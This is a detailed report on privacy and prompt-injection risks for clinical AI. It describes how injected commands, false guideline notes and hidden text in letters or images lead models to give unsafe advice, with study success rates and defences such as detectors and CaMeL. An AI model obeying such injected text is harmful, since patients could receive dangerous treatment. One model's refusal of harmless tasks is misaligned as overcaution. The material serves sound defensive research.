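A model cannot repeat names, addresses and record numbers that were removed before training. But removal software misses some identifiers, and an unusual combination of facts can identify someone without a name. CNIL also suggests removing duplicates and rare records. Removing duplicates has little downside, but removing rare records can make the model worse for patients with rare conditions.

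A watermark helps an owner prove that someone copied a model. The vendor trains its classifier to give odd answers to a few secret images, and if a rival's model gives the same odd answers, it is probably a copy. This kind of watermark is a backdoor, so the vendor must choose images that could never come from a real patient. Watermarks don't protect patients' privacy, and a thief may be able to remove one with further training.

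### Differential privacy

None of these measures puts a mathematical limit on what the model reveals about one patient. Differential privacy does, by requiring that training would have produced much the same result without that patient's record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

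Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Adding a record can raise a probability by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1. It can multiply the probability by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1, and by almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often 0.00001 or less.

Developers usually limit what a model can reveal about any one patient by changing the training step. They calculate how much each record would change the weights, scale down any change above a fixed size, add the changes together, and add random noise before updating the weights. Even an unusual patient's record then has only a limited effect, which the noise helps to hide.

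Each training run reduces privacy. *MediNet*, a system for training models across hospitals, treats ε as a budget. An administrator sets a total ε for each dataset, and the software rejects any training job that would exceed it. MediNet's documentation describes ε values below 1 as strong protection and advises against values above 10.

*DP-CARE*, which classifies social media posts about mental health, uses an ε of about 3 and describes this as moderate protection, but the formal guarantee at that level is weak. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. With δ = 0, differential privacy ensures that access to the model can raise this estimate to at most 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, so a model with a high ε may still be hard to attack, but differential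 privacy no longer guarantees that it will be.

#### What it costs in accuracy

The noise that protects patients can make the model less accurate. The table shows results collected in the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*. The figures are accuracy scores, except those for health records, which are AUC (also called AUROC).

| Data | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy |
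|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 99.5% | 97.4% (ε = 8) |
| Brain MRI | 88% | 78% (ε = 5.6) |
| Chest X-rays | 99% | about 90% (ε = 0.3) |
| Skin photographs | 69% | 61% (ε = 10); about 43% (ε = 3) |
| Tissue slides | 82% | 78% (ε = 10); 81% (ε = 2.9) |
| Health records | 80% | 68% (ε = 10); 66% (ε = 1) |

The loss of accuracy ranges from one to 26 percentage points, so a hospital cannot predict its own loss from someone else's study. On tissue slides, the model with stronger privacy was more accurate, which suggests that chance or differences in set-up affect some of these results.

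Average performance can also hide larger losses on rare cases. *FedMamba-IoMT*, a study of intrusion detection on networks of medical devices, found that stronger privacy protection reduced detection of rare attack types the most. Detection of rare diseases would probably suffer in the same way, because the method deliberately limits what a model can learn from a few unusual records.

Healthcare has no agreed value of ε, and *FedMamba-IoMT* cites published values from 0.1 to 10. A systematic review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that researchers typically choose ε from earlier papers or their own accuracy tests, with little clinical justification, and rarely ask patients. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* advises authors to report both ε and the loss of performance.

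#### When the guarantee has to cover many records

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record. With δ still taken as zero, changing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so changing k records one at a time can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

This matters for poisoning because limiting each record's influence sounds like a defence against bad records. Suppose ε = 1 and training on clean data has a 0.01% chance of producing a model with a particular backdoor.

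| Poisoned records | Largest possible multiple | Highest probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | No useful limit |
| 250 | about 10¹⁰⁸ | No useful limit |

The guarantee offers no useful protection against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used in their backdoor experiments. Limiting the multiple to 2.7 for all 250 would require an ε of 0.004, and the noise needed to reach that would probably ruin the model. Reducing each record's influence on training and adding noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but a hospital would have to test that.

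The same calculation applies to privacy. If Calder Point counts each clinical note as a record and a patient has 30 notes, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 30 for the patient, which gives her almost no protection. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask whether the stated ε covers a note, a visit or a whole patient.

### Can weights be personal data?

If someone can recover patient data from a model, privacy law may apply to the weights themselves. The fullest official answer on whether it does comes from Europe, and it would matter to Calder Point's vendor if the vendor trained on X-rays from European hospitals.

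The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though the file contains no readable records. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers any means that the owner or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

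This is a demanding test because the chance has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Memorising one patient's data out of 20,000 could be enough to fail it. Regulators may expect less testing of an internal model than of a public one, but the owner also has to consider accidental release. Differential privacy and failed attacks both count in the owner's favour, though the EDPB notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

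CNIL's guidance turns the opinion into a procedure and includes an example similar to Calder Point's summariser. A hospital trains a language model on publicly accessible text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes replace the patients' identities. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but none from the medical reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can test stronger attacks to find out. If someone later extracts patient data, the hospital may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

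CNIL also accepts that a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR, provided that users cannot reach the model itself and test attacks on the system fail. A hospital that keeps the weights on its own server would probably struggle to meet the first condition, because its administrators can open the file.

Under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The guidelines take account of the EU top court's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. If the same reasoning applies to weights, a hospital's model might be anonymous data for an independent research institute but not for the hospital. A cloud company running the model on the hospital's behalf would have to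 treat it as the hospital does. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would have added a similar principle to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation without reasonable means to identify the person, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the new definition would probably increase legal uncertainty, the privacy association IAPP reports. A compromise text of May 2026 dropped the definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the reform was still before the Council of the EU that June. A vendor planning a European release should therefore prepare for the test in Opinion 28/2024 and keep records of the attacks it has tried on its model. If the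 vendor cannot document effective measures to make the model anonymous, a regulator can find it in breach of the GDPR's accountability rules.

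## How prompt injection reaches clinical systems and how often it works

Before each appointment, Calder Point's summariser receives the team's instructions and the patient's record as one sequence of tokens. It writes the summary by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the preceding tokens. If a referral letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, because it cannot reliably distinguish the hospital's text from text written by outsiders.

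Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language that programs use to query them. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a user typed, the user can type a command and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends a fixed command with a gap in it:

`SELECT notes FROM records WHERE surname = ?`

It then sends the surname separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it only compares the surname with the ones it holds. If someone types a command to delete every record, the database searches for that text among the surnames and finds no match.

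Language models have no equivalent, as David C explains for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Developers can put markers around the record and train the model to treat everything between them as data. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are tokens too, and how reliably the model treats them as boundaries depends on its training. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

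### Direct and indirect attacks, commands and false statements

In a direct attack, the person using the model types the malicious text. People share these prompts on forums such as Reddit, and Yang and colleagues note that some get past the safeguards of commercial models.

According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), an indirect attack typically involves a user with a legitimate task, a model working for that user, and an outside source that contains the attacker's text. At Calder Point, these could be a doctor, the summariser and a letter that the attacker wrote a month earlier. The attacker can do this without a login or any mistake by the doctor.

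The injected text can be a command, such as an order to leave out the allergy list. It can also be a false statement that reads like ordinary clinical writing, such as a note that specialists have ruled out the patient's penicillin allergy. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not keep the false note out of the summary, because the summariser is supposed to use what the record contains.

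A false statement misleads models more often when it appears to come from an authority. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical questions and counted how often models gave up a correct answer. Models did so 69.5% of the time when the sentence was presented as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's own belief.

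### Routes into a hospital

An outsider only has to place text where the model will read it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other software as possible places, and hospitals have their own versions of these.

| Route | Who can write the text | Why staff may miss it |
|---|---|---|
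| Portal message | Patients, or anyone with a patient's password | It may be one line in a long message |
| Fax or referral letter | Outside practices, or anyone with the fax number | Staff may file it without reading every page |
| Copied note | Whoever wrote the original | The copy appears under a colleague's name |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Doctors see the model's answer, not the whole document |
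| Text inside an image | Outside imaging centres, or anyone who alters the file | It can be tiny or nearly invisible |
| Connected tool | The tool's operator, or someone who has broken into it | It passes between programs without appearing on screen |

A fax is an image, so text-recognition software must convert any injected sentence to text before the summariser can process it, and a clerk who looks at the page can read the sentence too. An electronic letter is easier to abuse because it can contain white text on a white background, which software extracts but people do not see.

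Copying a false statement into a clinical note can hide who made it. If a patient writes in a portal message that she no longer needs her blood thinner, and a clinician pastes the sentence into a progress note without naming the source, the summariser receives the patient's claim as a clinician's statement. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this makes the model much more likely to treat the claim as true.

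Some systems fetch documents from a database before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A letter in one patient's record normally affects only that patient, but a false guideline in a shared collection can affect every patient whose case leads the system to fetch it.

Images can carry prompt injections into vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients often bring scans from outside centres, sometimes on an unprotected disc. Calder Point's X-ray classifier is not open to prompt injection because it takes no instructions and returns only probabilities, though an attacker can still fool it by altering the pixels.

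Connected tools bring in text that the user may never see. In July 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT Health available across the United States, allowing people to link their medical records to its chatbot. In November, it announced that it would extend the service to its personal AI agents. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health can now offer suggestions without a new question from the patient. A sentence planted in a linked record might therefore influence advice the patient never requested.

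### From a wrong summary to a wrong order

Calder Point's summariser can only write text for a clinician, which gives some protection because the clinician may notice a mistake. But a doctor with ten minutes before an appointment will not usually check a summary against 200 pages of notes. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) observes that systems connected to health records can influence decisions even when they place no orders.

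An agent can act on an injected instruction before anyone notices. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated health-record system, gives them tools to read notes, medication lists and laboratory results, and to create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. David C advises developers to assume that an injection could do anything an attacker with direct access to the same tools could do.

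Tools that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. If Calder Point let the summariser both read records and send portal messages, instructions injected into a letter could make it copy a patient's history into a message to an attacker's account. Restricting each access token to one patient would limit the leak to that patient's history.

Researchers have made a health chatbot already in use produce unsafe text, which is different from causing an unsafe action. The telehealth company Doctronic runs the public chatbot and, in Utah, a system that renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In January 2026, researchers from the security company Mindgard fed the chatbot invented regulatory updates. It then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes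 meds* (2026). Mindgard reported the flaws twice that month, and both times Doctronic's support team closed the ticket within about two days.

Doctronic replied that the Utah system works differently. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports that the system can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190, and that it checks doses against outside databases. It cannot renew controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever the chatbot writes. If this description is accurate, Mindgard's attack could not have produced an opioid prescription. Mindgard tested only the public chatbot, so its work can't confirm or contradict the company's account.

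The chatbot's text could still reach someone able to act on it. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes clinical notes that contained the tripled dose and went to a real doctor. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but doctors rely on such notes. The researchers attacked the chatbot directly in their own session and did not target a real patient, so their test does not show that an outsider could manipulate another patient's conversation.

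### How often attacks succeed

#### Text added to the user's message

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report a 94.4% success rate for prompt injection. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. For each of 12 scenarios, they ran three conversations per model with an attack and three without.

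In the third exchange, their software added text to the patient's message. Some of this text used details of the patient's case to make a treatment seem reasonable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack counted as a success if the model gave an unsafe recommendation in the fourth exchange. It gave one in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in four of the 108 without an attack.

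The 94.4% figure is therefore correct, but it combines very different harms. In 45 of the 108 attacked conversations, the attack aimed to promote red ginseng, a herbal supplement, and it succeeded every time. Without those conversations, the success rate is 57 out of 63, or 90%. In one of the most dangerous scenarios, the attack tried to make the models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it every time. The manipulation also wore off in some conversations, and by the sixth exchange the unsafe advice remained in 75 of the 108.

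The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025. The attack worked five times out of five on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts per model are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since even five successes are consistent with any true rate above about 50%.

In both experiments, the attacker could change the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might. This gives the attacker a lot of power over the model, because developers train models to do what users ask. The results are much weaker evidence of how often a sentence injected through a fax would work.

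#### Text in documents and images

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested prompt injections placed in the user's question and in retrieved documents. They ran 13 open models and had another model rate the potential harm of each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows results for four of the models without added defences. "Moderate" means a rating of 2 or more, and "severe" means 3 or more.

| Model | Question: moderate / severe | Document: moderate / severe |
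|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 77.6% / 65.7% | 53.1% / 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.0% / 86.6% | 59.4% / 37.5% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion (medical) | 74.6% / 67.2% | 56.2% / 26.6% |
| Meditron, 70 billion (medical) | 97.0% / 94.0% | 81.2% / 53.1% |

Text injected in documents did less damage than text injected in questions, and the difference was greatest for severe harm, but it still led to at least moderate harm more than half the time in every model. Medical training gave no clear protection. The two groups of attacks used different medical questions, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

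The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because each model faced only 67 question attacks and 64 document attacks. The rating model's output was unreadable for more than a quarter of the answers across the whole study, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. They also did not subtract the harmful answers that a weak model would have given without an attack.

Clusmann and colleagues tested prompt injection on images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. In 594 attempts, they instructed four models from 2024 to report that nothing was wrong, placing the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. They measured success as the rise in the share of cancers missed, which was 33 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Reka Core and 67 for GPT-4o.

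Tiny or faint text, which people would probably overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers with faint text and 35% with no attack, which shows how much chance can affect results from so few images. The models identified the organ in the picture only 59% to 80% of the time, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis even without an attack. The study is now mainly useful as evidence that medical images can carry instructions to a model.

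#### Several agents discussing a case

Some experimental systems have several AI agents discuss a patient before deciding, in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether this stops prompt injection. They took 591 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and ended each patient's description with a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They used eight kinds of passage, two that gave the model commands and six that used persuasion.

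They counted a success only when the system had answered correctly without the passage and then switched to the attacker's answer.

| Model | Alone | MDAgents | MedAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 52.2% | 60.9% | Not reported |

MDAgents gives each case to one agent or to a team, depending on its difficulty, while MedAgents has specialists discuss every case until they agree. Discussion helped a little with Qwen, but with Llama the group did worse than one model alone. Every agent reads the same injected passage, so a majority vote does not cancel its effect. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one case in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds with one. (Checking clinical claims against the patient's findings cut the success rates in the table to between 4% and 7%.)

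Clusmann and colleagues had a similar result when they asked a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This check did not significantly help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

#### Newer commercial models

*MedMisBench* provides the best evidence on commercial models from 2026, though it tests false statements rather than commands. Zhou and colleagues assembled 10,932 questions and tested 11 model configurations. On average, a single false sentence made 51.5% of previously correct answers wrong. At the higher of the two reasoning settings tested, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4, 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

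A model's medical knowledge did not predict how well it resisted prompt injection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the original questions, at 83.5%, but kept fewer of its correct answers than the other two. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant and the Gemini models less resistant.

The average attack success rate fell sharply, to 18.7%, when the models also saw a true statement supporting the correct answer, even though they now saw a false statement for every wrong answer. This is mildly encouraging for the summariser, since a real record often contains correct information that contradicts a false note.

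Clinicians, clinical students and researchers also reviewed 89 of the attacked answers and found that 34 (38%) were wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. This percentage is not an estimate for all attacked answers, because 75 of the 89 reviewed answers were wrong, a much larger share than the overall success rate would suggest.

Companies have released newer models since these tests. They may resist better, but the Gemini results are a reason not to assume so.

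### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Even one set of results can produce very different success rates. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers in Clusmann and colleagues' images without an attack and 89% with one, so the attack's success rate could be reported as 89% or as the increase of 67 percentage points.

- Counting the rise in missed cancers, as Clusmann and colleagues do, gives 67%.
- Counting every unsafe answer after an attack, as the JAMA study by Lee and colleagues does, gives 89%.
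- Counting only answers that were right before the attack, as Sakib and colleagues do, gives at least 67 ÷ 78, or 86%.

Results also depend on the choice of models and judges. When Sakib and colleagues ran the document attacks from MPIB on newer models with a different judge, 26% to 33% of answers were harmful, compared with 53% to 92% originally.

The number of attempts also affects how often an attack works. In most of these tests, the attacker wrote the text once and never saw the model's answer. When Sakib and colleagues let an attacker revise the text up to five times after seeing Qwen's answers, two kinds of attack succeeded in 54% to 84% of 100 cases. Someone using a public chatbot can revise text this way, but someone sending a fax to Calder Point normally cannot, unless they have a copy of the same model to practise on. The hospital's base model is public, so an attacker could practise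 on that, though not on the fine-tuned version.

Sakib and colleagues also took their patient descriptions from exam questions. They caution that systems may behave differently on real records, which are longer and spread across many notes.

These experiments begin after the injected text has reached the model. To estimate its own risk, a hospital has to multiply the success rate by the chance that the text reaches the model. Suppose an attacker plants a false guideline in Calder Point's document collection. If the system retrieves it for 2% of questions and gives a harmful answer in half of those cases, the overall rate is 1%. For a letter in a patient's own record, the chance of reaching the model may be close to 100%, because the summariser is meant to read the whole record.

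## Defences against prompt injection

Nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably treat outside text only as data. Developers instead reword the prompt, screen documents before the model reads them, train the model to ignore embedded instructions, or restrict what it can do if an injection succeeds.

Sakib and colleagues compared their new defence with seven existing ones, using the two commands and six persuasive passages from their MedQA experiment. The table shows how often a passage turned a correct answer into the attacker's answer in MDAgents, one of the multi-agent systems in that experiment.

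| Defence | Qwen3.8 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (detector) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (specially trained Llama) | Not applicable | 54.7% |
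| Checking judgments against findings (new) | 3.7% | 7.4% |

### Warnings and delimiters

The easiest defence is to add a sentence warning the model that the record may contain text intended to change its task. This warning helped with Qwen but not with Llama, and delimiters made results slightly worse for both models.

Lee and colleagues got a similar result with MPIB, their test of harmful medical answers. They told each model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a retrieved document. The share of attacks that produced at least moderate harm fell from 53.1% to 45.3% for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and rose from 59.4% to 64.1% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. With 64 attacks per model, that is five fewer harmful answers for Qwen and three more for Llama, which could easily be chance. The change had a clearer side effect on the larger Meditron model, which wrongly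 refused 16.0% of harmless questions before it and 33.3% after.

A warning takes one line of text, so Calder Point may as well include one in the summariser's prompt. It should first check that the warning does not make the model refuse to summarise ordinary records.

### Detectors

A detector looks for injected text before the main model acts on it. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores text as injected or normal. DataSentinel gives a language model the suspect text along with a test instruction whose answer is known. If the model does not return that answer, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. PromptArmor asks a language model to find the injected passage, which the software then deletes.

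In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, PromptGuard 2 stopped every injected command but none of the persuasive passages. PromptArmor removed some of the persuasive passages, but a note claiming that specialists agreed on the wrong answer still worked 32.4% of the time with Qwen, compared with 38.3% without a defence. PromptArmor flagged nothing on MPIB and MedMisBench, where the injected text is persuasive but contains no commands.

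Lee and colleagues tried a different kind of filter, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites retrieved documents to neutralise instructions in them. Among the four large models in the earlier table of MPIB results, the filter left the rate of moderate or worse harm unchanged for three and lowered it by 1.5 percentage points for the fourth. The rate of severe harm fell for all four, including from 26.6% to 15.6% for the larger MedGemma model.

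In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, the system gave no answer for any record that PromptGuard 2 or DataSentinel flagged. If Calder Point copied that design, someone could block a patient's summary by faxing in an obvious injection. Setting aside the suspicious document and summarising the rest would avoid this.

False alarms are a serious practical problem even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose Calder Point screens 10,000 harmless documents a day with a detector that has a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector raises about 100 false alarms a day, which take staff five hours to check at three minutes each. If one malicious document arrives each week and the detector catches 90% of such documents, the hospital gets about 700 false alarms a week and an average of 0.9 real ones. Only about one alarm in 780 is genuine, so staff will soon stop reading them carefully.

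A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce seven false alarms a week, and about one alarm in nine would be real. But a hospital would have to test many harmless documents to confirm a rate that low. If it tested 100 and got no false alarms, the true rate could still be 3%.

### Models trained to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can also train the model itself by showing it documents that contain instructions and rewarding answers that continue the user's task. The model gradually learns to give a document less authority than the user.

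Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, did poorly in the medical test. It cut the overall attack success rate in MDAgents only from 60.9% to 54.7%, and accuracy on cases without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. The training helped against commands, and the success rate of one fell from 99.8% to 68.6%. But the success rate of a passage presented as a specialist's opinion rose from 35.8% to 45.3%. That passage contains no commands, so training a model to ignore commands doesn't teach it to discount the passage.

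Recent commercial models resist injected commands much better than older ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel bookings. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since adaptive attackers have broken every leading model covered in large-scale tests. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the well-known test environment with attacks.

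These attacks were designed to make models take actions, such as sending a malicious link. A good score on them is weak evidence that a model will resist false clinical statements. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, such statements still misled GPT-5.4 more than a third of the time.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Other defences are designed to limit the damage from injections, on the assumption that some will fool the model. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. Suppose a doctor at Calder Point tells an agent: "Find the date of the next visit in the latest cardiology letter and send it to the scheduling desk."

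1. A planning model sees the doctor's request and a list of available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the date and sends it to the scheduling desk.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. To get the date, the interpreter passes the letter to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
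4. The interpreter stores the date with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. One policy might let data from a patient's record go only to staff who are treating her.

If the letter contains a hidden order to email the patient's history to an outside address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model cannot send email and no step in the program does. The model can still return the wrong date. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that keeping the two models apart protects the planned sequence of actions but does not guarantee that the data passing through are correct. Policies can limit where a false date goes, but they cannot detect that it is false.

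#### What it stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialist agents. Running CaMeL on every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. In one, the main agent copied text from a website into its request to a messaging agent, whose planning model then treated the attacker's words as part of a trusted request. The researchers then sent outside text through a separate channel that the planning model could not access, and no attack succeeded after that. Calder Point would need the same separation if its summariser passed text to a scheduling agent.

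On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If the cardiology letter says "see attached schedule", a clerk will open the attachment, but CaMeL's program will do so only if the planning model allowed for one.

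Smaller models lose much more of their ability to complete tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because some models often failed to write a program that would run. In another test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model like Calder Point's would probably lose about as much.

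Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a simpler design for small models. Before reading any outside text, the model has to commit to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then blocks an action unless the recipient, amount or record it affects appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

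Those success rates leave out one of the benchmark's attacks, which aims only to make the agent include a particular sentence in its final answer. CapLite does not defend against this attack, which is the most important one for a record summariser because its only output is text.

### Least privilege in a healthcare application

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured how much restricting permissions helps when the attacker wants a false medical report. The study's application writes reports on invented patients, including whether they have Covid-19. In its original design, a single agent had all the data and tools, and the user could edit the prompt, which was stored on their own computer.

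Kearns moved the prompt to the server and divided the work among four agents, giving each one only the data and tools it needed. Software blocked any tool call not on an agent's list and screened report requests for injected text. With these changes, the average success rate across five small commercial models fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through retrieved documents and from 42% to 25% for attacks through text fields in the patient's record. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, but the typical report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report.

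The benefit depended heavily on what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved document | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

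No attack on the redesigned system revealed a patient's record. But an attacker needs no extra permissions to change a diagnosis, because writing the diagnosis is the agent's job. Two false notes written as a physician's instructions worked on every model in both designs. Screening stopped at most 6 of the 43 attacks that failed only after the redesign. It rejected blunt orders to ignore previous instructions but missed instructions written as clinical notes.

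The original design was unusually weak, which makes the overall improvement look more impressive than it is. Kearns was also the only person to score the attacks, and sorted them by goal after seeing the results. Even so, scoring errors would not easily explain a fall from 40% to zero for one goal and almost no change for another.

### Checking judgments against findings

The new defence in the comparison by Sakib and colleagues deals directly with false clinical statements and starts after the system has answered.

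1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, medical history and test results. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
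4. Software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what remains.

One test case was a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After the researchers added a note claiming that experts preferred reassurance, it recommended reassurance instead. The checking model kept the genuine judgment that the baby was at high risk, because a detectable viral load supported it, and rejected the experts' supposed view. MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

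Detectors miss injected notes that look like real ones. Another defence is to check whether the patient's findings support the note. Models are good at this check when it is a separate task. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed an injected passage and asked the same model to check the passage against the findings. The model rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time.

The defence depends on separating the two kinds of sentence. Without the labelling step, the injected note was treated as evidence for its own claims, and the false expert consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

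#### Where it fails

The defence also deletes correct judgments that the checking model cannot confirm. Adding a correct expert note to the MedQA cases raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence running. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence. A hospital using the defence would lose some specialist advice in the cases where its own model is least able to answer correctly.

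The defence also accepts findings as given, so if an attacker invents one, such as "Penicillin skin test negative", the defence will treat it as evidence. An attacker who revised the passage after seeing each answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, down from 54–84%.

The defence was less effective on MPIB. It reduced harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen by about half, from 26.5% to 14.1%, whereas on MedQA it removed more than 80% of successful attacks. Part of the reason may be that MPIB also counts harmful answers that a model gives without any attack, which removing injected text cannot prevent.

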